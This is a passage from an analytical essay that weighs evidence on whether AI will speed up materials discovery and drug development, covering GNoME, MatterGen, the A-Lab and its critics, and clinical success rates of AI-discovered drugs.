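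In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. As of early October, then, the slowdown rested mainly on decisions that companies could reverse.

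Ord lists firmer options, including enforced pauses at certain levels of capability and limits on how much capability may rise each month. A limit on the percentage rise would rule out super-exponential growth for as long as it held. Local opposition can also slow AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

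A temporary pause could matter over five years. In the worked example, knowledge under the strong loop reaches 3.1 after five years. If all progress stopped for one year, it would reach only 2.4, slightly less than under the weak loop without a pause. A pause only in training new models would affect laboratories less, because they could keep using existing models and finish experiments already under way.

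## Whether predicted materials become usable ones

AI already proposes far more new materials than laboratories can make, and making a compound is only an early step towards a product. Most of this surplus dates from November 2023, when Google DeepMind announced the results of GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), so there are three years of evidence about what happens to such predictions.

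### GNoME and the meaning of "stable"

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how GNoME searched for stable crystals. Software altered known crystals, for example by swapping one element for a similar one, and produced more than a billion candidates. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy and filtered out those that looked unstable. The team then calculated the energies of the remaining candidates with density functional theory, a slower approximation from quantum mechanics, and retrained the network on the results. The share of the network's picks that were stable according to the slower calculation rose from less than 6% at the start to more than 80% after six rounds.

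This is a feedback loop, and it ran fast because the new data came from computer calculations rather than furnace experiments. It also had diminishing returns, because the network's error fell as a power law and each further halving takes several times as much data.

"Stable" here means only that a compound's atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known substances. Researchers call the set of lowest-energy substances the convex hull. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB with an energy 1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom below that of the separate elements. Atoms in the proportions A₃B could form AB and leftover A, which averages 0.50 eV below. A proposed A₃B at 0.52 eV below therefore counts as stable, by 0.02 eV. But if somebody then predicts A₂B at 0.75 eV below, the same atoms could reach 0.56 eV below by forming A₂B and leftover A, so A₃B would no longer count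 as stable.

GNoME has two totals because the structures it predicted compete for stability with one another as well as with known substances. It found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the substances in existing databases, but only 381,000, about 17%, remained once the team also compared them with each other. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), DeepMind's announcement, uses the larger number in its title. The smaller number is still about eight times the 48,000 stable crystals that researchers had identified before, mostly by calculation. Later discoveries could show that some of the 381,000 are not stable either. A more accurate calculation confirmed 84% of the two- and three-element compounds and 87% of the four-element compounds that the team tested.

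Stability doesn't determine whether anyone can make a compound. Diamond can be made even though it is less stable than graphite. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) deals with hafnium oxides whose useful form typically lies 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable one, so a search restricted to stable structures would miss it. A predicted compound may also be stable but impossible to make. In *Evaluating the synthesis and synthesizability of computationally-predicted materials*, Sun (2024) asked a conference audience whether they had been given a predicted material that nobody could make, and whether they had spent more than six months, a year or two years trying.

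By the time of publication, chemists elsewhere had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, about 0.2% of the 381,000. These show that GNoME's predictions can be right, but the chemists didn't make them because of GNoME. A later total would be hard to compile, since a chemist who makes a compound may not know that GNoME predicted it. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in inorganic chemistry, still describes the gap as millions of predicted structures against the several hundred made by publication. The main database of inorganic crystals gains 16,000 to 20,000 entries a year. At that pace, chemists would need about 20 years to make all 381,000, even if they made nothing else.

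### How many of the predictions are new

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked whether GNoME's compounds were new, believable and useful, and found little evidence of compounds that were all three. Their main objection concerns disorder. In many real crystals, two similar elements share the same positions at random. GNoME's calculations can't represent shared positions, so they give each element its own. They also assume absolute zero, where an ordered arrangement can be the most stable. At the temperature of a furnace, a random arrangement is usually more stable, and the ordered one doesn't form. A compound that GNoME lists as new may therefore be an imaginary, ordered version of a disordered material that chemists already know.

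GNoME predicts a compound in which terbium and samarium stay separate, although the two elements are so alike that chemists expect them to mix. A stranger entry has 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, and many of the fluorine atoms are paired as molecules of fluorine gas inside the crystal. About 42,000 entries, or 11%, contain strongly radioactive elements, some of which exist only in minute quantities.

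Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and traced every one to a known structure. Even if a quarter of GNoME's entries had no known relative, a sample of ten would miss them all about 6% of the time. But a check of the full list also suggests artificial ordering. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list account for about a third of it, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. In the database of known inorganic crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it accounts for 1% of the entries. Keeping similar elements apart tends to lower a crystal's symmetry in this way. Merchant and colleagues count more than 45,500 new structure types among their discoveries, and artificial ordering may have inflated that number too.

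Whether a compound is new matters more for a count of discoveries than for a count of products. A battery maker can use a compound that was published decades ago, and a new composition within a familiar structure can be valuable. Cheetham and Seshadri report from their earlier research that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring compounds that were already known, so they would welcome a catalogue ten times larger if the entries were real.

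Searching such a catalogue for a particular use leaves far fewer candidates. GNoME's list yielded 528 promising lithium conductors, which solid-state batteries need, and 15 new candidates from a family of oxides that might replace the usual battery cathode (the positive electrode). Researchers can also search structures already in databases. *Low-Dimensional Materials* describes a search of 150,000 structures that found 887 that might be peeled into sheets a few atoms thick. None of the 887 were in the standard lists of such materials, and like the GNoME candidates, they are still predictions.

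### Asking for a property first

GNoME generates crystals for which people must then find uses, whereas Microsoft's MatterGen starts from the intended use. It begins with atoms in random positions and adjusts them step by step until they form a plausible crystal that meets the user's requirements, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. The original preprint, *MatterGen* (2023), proposed strong magnets made from elements with a low risk of shortages. *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, the later journal paper, reports that MatterGen's structures are more than twice as likely to be new and stable as those of earlier generators.

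As a demonstration, the developers made one of its proposals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen meant to resist compression. The compound's measured stiffness was within 20% of the target.

The compound was not new, according to Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*. MatterGen predicted an ordered crystal and the laboratory obtained a disordered one, which Juelsholt identifies as a material first reported in 1971. It was in MatterGen's own training data. The software that checked for novelty missed the match, partly because there is more than one way to write down the same crystal. The proportions of tantalum and chromium in the sample also differed from the intended ones, by Juelsholt's analysis. The developers' analysis had treated the atoms as perfectly motionless, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions.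 (Juelsholt grants that his own figures may be off, because he had to guess at details of the instrument.)

The known material also performs slightly better, with a stiffness of 181 gigapascals compared with 169 for MatterGen's version. So MatterGen should have found the best composition in this family, but it proposed a similar, worse one.

One compound isn't enough to show how often MatterGen does this. Juelsholt looked through its other published predictions and recognised only some iron oxides, which the developers had already flagged as probably disordered. His complaint is that generating proposals faster doesn't help much if a crystal expert has to check whether each one is new.

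### The A-Lab's 17 days

The A-Lab at Berkeley tested whether robots could relieve the next bottleneck, which is making the compounds. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, chose compounds that the Materials Project, a public database, marked as theoretical and calculated to be stable or very nearly so. They excluded compounds that contained toxic, radioactive or very rare elements, as well as those for which they found published recipes. That left 432, of which 146 would survive in open air, and ingredients were readily available for 57.

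For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients, based on how chemists had made similar compounds. A second model suggested a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, then heated them in one of four furnaces, keeping them at full temperature for four hours. Another robot ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so software compared each sample's pattern with the one predicted for the target. If less than half the sample was the target, the software chose another recipe based on what had formed instead. People refilled the powders and cleaned the sample holders.

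The A-Lab ran for 17 days and tried 353 recipes. The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* claimed 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the X-ray data for the 36 compounds that the A-Lab's team classed as full successes. They found at least one problem with 35 of the compounds and concluded that none was new.

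| Problem found by Leeman and colleagues | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The expected X-ray pattern fits the data very badly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

Some compounds had several problems. The most common, which also affects GNoME, was that the calculations assumed an ordered arrangement of atoms when the real material may be disordered. Five of the A-Lab's products, for example, combined lead and antimony with a third metal. The calculations treated all five as ordered, but chemists had reported disordered versions of them in the 1980s. For three of the five, the ordered and disordered versions would be hard to tell apart with X-rays, because the metals scatter X-rays almost equally.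 Leeman and colleagues argue that a laboratory in that position should assume it has made the known compound until other tests show otherwise. They worked partly from data traced from published graphs, and say that their interpretations may not be final.

The A-Lab's team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, eventually published *Author Correction*, explaining that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound because it had been in the training data. After analysing the remaining 40 by hand, they stood by their results for 36 and judged the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis, and the paper's title no longer includes "novel".

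The corrected result is 36 successes from 57 targets, with no claim that the compounds are new to science. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Szymanski's group counts a disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman's group considers it a known compound that the A-Lab failed to recognise. In the corrected paper, Szymanski's group also counts samples with substantial impurities, although chemists normally purify a new compound before reporting it.

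The A-Lab's failures are probably the most useful part of the experiment for a forecast of faster progress. The calculated stability of a target didn't clearly predict whether the robots could make it, although all the targets were near the borderline of stability. Of the 17 compounds that the A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow for its four-hour firing. When people reground some of these samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. In three other cases the calculation of stability was probably wrong. Better software could fix those three and could learn to order longer firings, but longer firings would add time to the experiments.

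### What self-driving laboratories have produced since

The A-Lab made about two compounds a day, or roughly 770 a year if it never stopped. At that pace, 100 such laboratories would need about five years to make as many compounds as GNoME predicted. That would be expensive but not absurd. Making the compounds GNoME actually predicted would be harder, because the A-Lab's team had chosen compounds that were safe, stable in air and made from ingredients they could easily get.

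Not every automated laboratory looks for new compounds. As the *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) notes, a self-driving laboratory's goal may instead be to improve a known process. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from 2026, describes a system called AMANDA that can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices in a working day, initially solar cells. A related system varied ten settings in the manufacture of solar cells from perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light well, and reached efficiencies above 23%. These devices are variations on a recipe, so 216 a day doesn't mean 216 new materials. But tuning a recipe is closer to what a manufacturer needs. (The same review repeats the A-Lab's original figure of 41 new compounds, so the uncorrected number is still in circulation.)

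The A-Lab needed about ten recipes for each compound it made. At that ratio, if Google DeepMind's British laboratory handled 300 samples a day, it would make about 30 compounds a day, or 11,000 a year. That is more than half the number chemists worldwide now add to the main inorganic database each year, so a few such laboratories could produce a noticeable increase in confirmed compounds before 2031. Whether those compounds were new would depend on solving the problem of disorder.

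Start-ups have raised large sums on similar hopes. Periodic Labs opened in September 2025 with $300 million and plans to search for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. One of its founders, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab. Lila Sciences, which had raised more than $500 million by the end of 2025, has said that within months its AI found new catalysts for making hydrogen. Outsiders could check GNoME, MatterGen and the A-Lab because their developers published structures or measurements, and those checks weakened the claim of novelty in each case. That is a good reason to discount similar claims from companies until they release comparable data.

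President Trump launched the US government's programme, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories into one platform for AI. The department's goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. That is about 7% a year, whereas a fivefold rise in five years would require 38% a year. The idea goes back at least to July 2018, when the Department of Energy (2018) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology held a workshop to plan a multi-year programme that would use AI and autonomous systems to discover and develop energy materials.

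More laboratories won't necessarily produce proportionally more knowledge. Ding points out that each automated laboratory can explore only what its equipment and fixed conditions allow, and may accumulate errors specific to its setup as it learns from its own results. A furnace that runs slightly hot could skew thousands of later experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment is still short.

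### A study of products that MIT disowned

For about six months, a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, seemed to show how much AI-driven discovery would raise the number of products. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, claimed that a large American company had given its 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, in random order. The paper was released in late 2024. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and their work led to 17% more product innovation. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little because they wasted time testing false leads.

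On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truthfulness of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and from the journal considering it, and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. Student privacy rules kept MIT from publishing the outcome of its review, so outsiders don't know everything it found, but the paper's figures no longer deserve any weight.

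The figures were easy to believe because both sides of the debate could use them. Optimists could cite the 44% increase in materials, and sceptics could cite how the gain shrank closer to market. That pattern may well be right, since in software AI raised coding activity far more than it raised releases. But for materials, the evidence on products now consists mainly of individual cases and companies' own announcements, which can't give an average effect.

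### From grams to a market

The A-Lab makes a few grams of a compound at a time. An electric car's battery contains roughly 100 kilograms of cathode material, tens of thousands of times as much. A large furnace heats powder less evenly than a small one, and ingredients that cost little by the gram may be unaffordable by the tonne. Engineers usually build a pilot plant to find such problems before anybody pays for a factory.

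Qualification can begin with samples from the pilot plant, but the buyer also needs results from the full production line. Carmakers repeatedly charge and discharge battery cells, heat them, freeze them and deliberately damage them. Testers can speed up ageing by running cells hotter than normal. But the extra heat may cause failures that would never happen on the road and may not reveal others that would, so carmakers also want data from ordinary use.

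The history of successful materials gives a rough idea of how long all this takes:

| Material | First reported for this use | First commercial sales | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium–iron–boron magnets | 1983 | About 1985–86 | 2–3 years |
| Lithium iron phosphate cathodes | 1997 | About 2005–06 | 8–9 years |
| Lithium cobalt oxide cathodes | 1980 | 1991 | 11 years |
| Perovskite solar cells | 2009 | About 2022–24 | 13–15 years |

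These four all succeeded, so this list excludes materials that took just as long and failed. The dates are for first sales, not wide use. Lithium iron phosphate went into power tools first, and took until about 2024 to supply nearly half of the world's electric-car battery capacity.

The causes of delay differ between materials. John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported lithium cobalt oxide in 1980, but a safe battery also needed a suitable negative electrode. Akira Yoshino built a working cell with a carbon electrode in 1985, and Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991. Lithium iron phosphate conducted electricity badly until researchers learned to make the particles very small and coat them with carbon. Perovskite solar cells quickly became more efficient but broke down in heat, light and damp.

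AI could probably have shortened some of this. Finding an electrode to match a known cathode is a search problem, and self-driving laboratories are good at tuning settings such as coatings and particle sizes. But if Sony's engineers had got the complete cell from AI in 1980, and the remaining work had still taken six years, lithium-ion batteries would have arrived in 1986. By the formula for steps in sequence, that is a speed-up of about 1.8.

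The magnets show that a new material doesn't always take a decade to come into use. They replaced samarium–cobalt magnets, which were expensive and depended on an unreliable supply of cobalt, so customers already wanted an alternative. Manufacturers could also adapt their existing methods for making magnets. A material that fits into an existing production line and product needs much less validation than one that requires a new kind of device. If AI does cause a surge of new materials in products by 2031, most of them will probably be replacements like this, such as a cheaper catalyst for an existing reactor or a better coating for a familiar cathode.

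The schedule is very tight for anything more ambitious. If AI completed a cell design on the first day of 2027 and development took as long as Sony's, the cell would go on sale in 2033. To go on sale by the end of 2031, it would have to get through scale-up and qualification in less than five years, even with no time spent on discovery. Lithium cobalt oxide took 11 years to go from first report to sale. At that pace, the materials that first go on sale in 2031 would be ones that chemists reported in 2020, before GNoME existed.

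A surge would require many materials to go through scale-up and testing at once, so pilot plants and test equipment would need to multiply along with the robots that make samples. Companies would have to start building them soon, before they knew which predicted materials were worth producing. The hardest step to shorten is the test of how long a material lasts. If researchers found a measurement in the first few weeks of use that reliably predicted failure years later, buyers could approve materials much sooner, and AI may well help to find one. But buyers would want to see it proved on materials that had aged for years, and new kinds of materials, whose ways of failing nobody has seen yet, have not aged that long.

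## Whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often in trials

Unlike new materials, which fall short of the market for many reasons, new drugs fail mainly because they don't work well enough in people. The success rate therefore matters more to a forecast than the number of candidates. Testing ten times as many AI-proposed candidates would require funding and patients for ten times as many trials, whereas doubling the share that succeed would produce twice as many medicines from the same number of trials.

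### Where candidates fail

*2026 Healthcare Outlook* (Wright, DeGagne and colleagues, 2025), a forecast from the investment-data firm PitchBook, takes its baseline pass rates from an industry study of trials between 2011 and 2020. These rates are close to the newsletter essay's figures for 2023. At the study's rates, 520 of every 1,000 candidates that enter trials reach Phase II, 151 reach Phase III and about 80 win approval.

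Phase II has the lowest pass rate, 29%, because it is usually the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients. A drug can fail there even if it blocks its target protein as intended, because blocking that protein may not do much for the disease. The chemist Derek Lowe blames most failures on poor choices of target and on toxicity that nobody predicted, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Software is far better at calculating how tightly a molecule binds to a protein than at predicting whether the target is a good choice or the drug will be toxic. Michael Levitt, who shared a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemistry, told a Shanghai conference that "we don't have good computer models for patients", as City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reported.

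AI could help by designing better molecules or by choosing better targets. Most of the evidence so far is about molecules.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test of whether AI can choose a drug target. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and often kills the patient. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the protein TNIK as a target, then used generative AI to design a molecule that blocks it. The software generated molecules that could form a hydrogen bond with one part of the protein and fill a deep pocket in another. Insilico went from choosing the target to having a drug candidate in about 18 months, and the drug passed a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people.

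The Phase IIa trial had 71 patients in China, divided among a placebo and three dosing schedules, so each group had about 18 people. They took the drug or the placebo for 12 weeks alongside their usual medicines. The trial was mainly about safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the results with 95% confidence intervals:

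| Group | Average change in lung capacity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml |
| Placebo | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |

The difference is about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of about −10 to 250 ml, which narrowly includes zero, so chance alone could explain the difference. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that the gain of 98.4 ml exceeds the roughly 80 ml considered clinically important, but the lower end of its interval is far below 80 ml. Larger doses did seem to work better, as one would expect if the drug works. Patients on the highest dose also reported less coughing, though quality-of-life results were mostly inconclusive.

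In September 2026 the first patient took rentosertib in a Phase III trial, which will compare it with a placebo in 320 people at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks. If Insilico splits the patients evenly, each group will be about nine times as large as in Phase IIa, which would cut the uncertainty by about two thirds. The trial would then likely detect a true benefit of 119 ml. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives October 2029 as the registry's estimate for the main results.

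Success would be a real achievement for AI because, according to one of the trial's lead investigators, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. But one successful drug would not show how often Insilico's AI chooses well. That would require results from many of the company's more than 30 programmes.

### Zasocitinib and the dispute over the label

Zasocitinib, Takeda's pill for psoriasis, is much closer to reaching patients. AIAIAI.FYI reports that in two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of people who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In another Phase III trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, over 2.5 times the share on deucravacitinib, an approved pill with the same target. The FDA has granted the application priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

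If zasocitinib is approved, many journalists will call it the first AI-designed drug. Peter Tummino, head of research at Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Nimbus began work around 2016 with the software firm Schrödinger, using free energy perturbation, which calculates from the physics of the atoms how much more or less tightly a molecule would bind if part of it were changed. Nimbus combined these calculations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds.

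AI didn't discover the drug's target, the protein TYK2, either. Bristol Myers Squibb had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, and Nimbus built a better molecule for the same target. Bristol Myers Squibb won approval for its own drug, deucravacitinib, in 2022.

Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered depends on whether physics simulation is AI, and on whether AI has to find the target as well as the molecule. Neither question has an agreed answer, and the FDA is unlikely to settle them because its draft guidance on AI doesn't cover its use in early discovery. A forecaster who asks when the FDA will approve an AI-discovered drug therefore has to say in advance whether zasocitinib counts.

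The "AI-designed" label matters less if the aim is to learn what software can do. Zasocitinib is strong evidence that computation can help chemists make a better molecule for a proven target, but not that AI can find new targets. Drugs for new targets are more likely to fail in Phase II.

### Mprosevir

In 2026 China's regulator gave conditional approval to Mprosevir, a drug that its developers describe as AI-assisted, for adults with mild to moderate COVID-19. Conditional approval generally lets a company sell a drug while it gathers more evidence. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that it took three and a half years to go from discovering the candidate to finishing its trials.

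The team at Westlake University and its partners started with a DNA-encoded library of 49 billion compounds. Each compound carries a DNA tag, so chemists can test them all together and read the tags to see which ones stuck to the target. Screening left just over 100 promising compounds. An AI model cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine were highly active in laboratory tests. After checking toxicity and metabolism, the team chose one and spent two years improving and testing it, again with help from AI.

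Most of the narrowing therefore came from the library, which reduced the field by a factor of nearly 500 million. The AI reduced it by a further factor of about 11. Six hits out of nine is impressive, but the developers would have to test the compounds the AI rejected to show how much of that result was due to the AI. If half of the rejected compounds were also active, the AI saved some laboratory work but added little to the quality of the drug.

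Mprosevir counts as one new medicine in a tally of products, whatever the AI contributed. It is weak evidence about success rates, because a single success doesn't show how many similar projects failed.

### Drugs that failed

Several AI drugs have failed. In January 2020, Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had entered Phase I after less than 12 months of exploratory research. The usual time was about four and a half years, as IntuitionLabs notes. Sumitomo dropped the drug after Phase I. VRG50635, which Verge Genomics found with AI as a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, didn't get past an early trial either, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

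REC-994 is the most instructive failure because it looked like a success at first. Recursion developed it for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. The company used software to analyse images of diseased cells and look for compounds that made them appear healthy. In a Phase II trial, brain scans after a year suggested that the highest dose might be shrinking the lesions. Longer follow-up didn't confirm this, and patients didn't clearly feel or function better, so Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Rentosertib's encouraging results come from only 12 weeks of treatment, so longer follow-up might not confirm them either.

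Not every dropped drug has failed, though. Recursion reported good early results for another drug, REC-4881, in an inherited bowel condition, but gave it lower priority for patients with certain mutations in a review of its whole portfolio. Companies also run out of money. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes widespread cuts to staff and trials at AI drug companies in 2025. A success rate would be too low if it counted every abandoned drug as a scientific failure, and too high if it left them all out.

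### The success rates so far

The most cited figures come from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, who examined the drugs of companies built around AI. Two newer sources have since added to them:

| Source | Phase I | Phase II | Size of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024 | 80–90% | 40% | 24 drugs in Phase I, 10 in Phase II |
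| IQVIA Institute, 2026 | 75% | On par with similar companies | Described as relatively small |
| PYMNTS, 2026 | No figure | 45%, against 29% for the industry | Described as limited |

The advantage in Phase I is probably real. In the 2024 study, 21 of 24 molecules passed, while estimates of the usual pass rate range from 40% to 65%. Even at 65%, 21 or more of 24 would pass by chance only about 1% of the time. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a similar advantage from a better comparison. IQVIA, a health-data company, checked that each programme had used AI, then compared small companies' AI programmes with other programmes at companies of the same type and size.

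Jayatunga and colleagues argue that AI is good at finding molecules with drug-like properties, which is what Phase I tests. Another possibility is that AI companies are advancing weak drugs. Passing Phase I is partly a business decision, and a start-up with one promising drug and impatient investors has a strong incentive to continue. Roland replies that if this were happening, more of those drugs would fail in Phase II, and so far they haven't. This is a good argument, but it relies on a small number of Phase II results.

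Four of the ten Phase II trials passed, but ten trials are too few to show much. If the true pass rate were 29%, four or more out of ten would still pass about a third of the time. The result is consistent with any true rate from about 12% to 74%. Wright and colleagues describe 40% as in line with historical averages, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* says that it beats the industry average of 29%. Whether 40% is an improvement depends on the baseline. Wright and colleagues' own table also uses 29%, and 40% is a relative improvement of 38% over that.

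The newer figure of 45% comes from PYMNTS, a business news site, which attributes it to companies built around AI and says that the clinical data are limited. The 29% it is compared with matches the industry study of 2011 to 2020, so the two figures may cover different years as well as different companies. The 45% is stronger evidence if it comes from more trials. If the true rate were 29%, at least 9 of 20 drugs would pass by luck about 9% of the time, but at least 45 of 100 would pass by luck very rarely. Researchers would need results from nearly 70 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 29% to 45%. Until somebody publishes the trials behind the 45%, IQVIA's finding of no difference in Phase II deserves more weight, because IQVIA compared similar companies.

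Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. According to IntuitionLabs, the 2025 paper on the Phase IIa trial of Insilico's rentosertib also said that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as other drugs. According to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited".

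Drug companies' contracts are also consistent with this uncertainty. In March 2026 Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion, but only $115 million, about 4%, was up front. The rest depends on later success. Such contracts are common for conventional drugs too, so they show mainly that AI hasn't made buyers willing to take on much more of the risk.

### Easy targets and selective labels

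A larger sample would settle the question only if the comparison were fair. According to Roland, most of the AI programmes that IQVIA examined used AI to design a molecule, typically for an already known target. If another drug has shown that acting on a target helps patients, the next drug for that target is much more likely to pass Phase II, however it was designed. A group of AI drugs with many proven targets could therefore beat the industry average even if the AI had contributed nothing.

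The same reasoning makes an equal pass rate hard to interpret. Matching their rivals' Phase II pass rate would be disappointing if AI companies had chosen safer targets, but impressive if they had chosen riskier new ones. The mix of diseases also matters, because cancer drugs fail more often than most. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with conventional drugs for the same disease whose targets had similar evidence behind them.

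Labels can also distort the rates. Companies can describe a drug as AI-discovered when the results are good and say less about the AI when they are bad. Some analysts count every drug from a company built around AI, while others count only drugs for which AI played a confirmed part. Primack and Rychlewski mention a Phase III cancer trial by Moderna and Merck that uses AI to choose tumour targets for individual patients, and it is unclear whether the treatment counts as an AI-discovered drug. Such choices matter in small samples: if four drugs out of ten have passed, adding or removing one changes the pass rate by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

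The label "AI-designed" will probably become less useful as AI spreads. If nearly every company uses AI to design molecules, there won't be a conventional group left for comparison, and the measure to watch will be the whole industry's success rate. Roland reports that this rate didn't change in 2025.

### The ceiling

Suppose the 45% is right and applies to every drug, not just those from AI companies. The number of drugs that pass Phase II would then rise by a factor of 45/29, or about 1.6. If nothing else changed, 1,000 candidates would yield about 124 approvals instead of 80. Wright and colleagues expect more than this, because they also forecast a large gain in Phase I:

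| Stage | Usual pass rate | Forecast with AI | Gain | Gain if nothing failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% | 80% | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Phase II | 29% | 40% | 1.4-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Phase III | 58% | 60% | 1.03-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Regulator's review | 91% | 92% | 1.01-fold | 1.1-fold |
| All stages | 7.9% | 17.7% | 2.2-fold | 12.7-fold |

More than doubling the number of approvals from the same candidates would be a historic improvement for the drug industry. If the overall success rate climbed steadily from 7.9% to 17.7% over five years, it would add about 17% a year to the growth of approvals during that time, but nothing after it stopped climbing.

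Even if every candidate won approval, the number of approved drugs would rise less than 13-fold, which is fewer than four doublings. The hypothetical accelerating path at the start, from 50 drugs a year to 432 in five years, requires an 8.6-fold rise. Higher success rates could in theory supply all of that if about 68% of candidates won approval. But by the sixth year the path requires a 36-fold rise, which no success rate can provide.

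For growth to keep accelerating, the number of candidates entering trials must also rise, eventually at an increasing rate, and AI-discovered drugs must become a much larger share of the total. Jayatunga and colleagues counted only 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in clinical development, or about 1%. If the success rate of those 67 doubled and the rest stayed the same, total approvals would rise by only about 1%. The share has probably grown since, but it would have to be far larger for AI's success rate to determine the industry's.

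Testing more candidates could also lower the success rate. Companies currently choose which molecules are worth the cost of a trial, and if they tested ten times as many, they would have to include some that they now reject. The venture capitalist Bruce Booth, who believes in AI for biology, expects an abundance of AI-designed drugs to worsen the industry's productivity problem at first (Pearlman, 2026, *The Power of the Gatekeeper*). Higher pass rates in Phase I would also increase spending, because every extra drug that passes needs a Phase II trial. Raising the pass rate from the usual 52% to 80% would increase the number of Phase II trials per 1,000 candidates from 520 to 800.

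The number of candidates entering trials has not surged so far. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that trial starts fell slightly in most areas of medicine between 2024 and 2025, in line with the trend in Phase I. It counts 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025 and forecasts 70 to 80 a year over the next five years, based on drugs already in late-stage development and historical success rates. If 1.6 times as many of those drugs succeeded, there would be about 110 to 125 launches a year. But most drugs that will reach patients by 2031 are already in Phase II or past it, so a better way of choosing targets in 2027 would come too late for them.

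## Whether the path from candidate to approved drug can get shorter

A drug that enters human trials today usually takes most of a decade to win approval. AI can speed up the work before trials, but a surge of new medicines by the end of 2031 would also require much shorter trials.

### Where the years go

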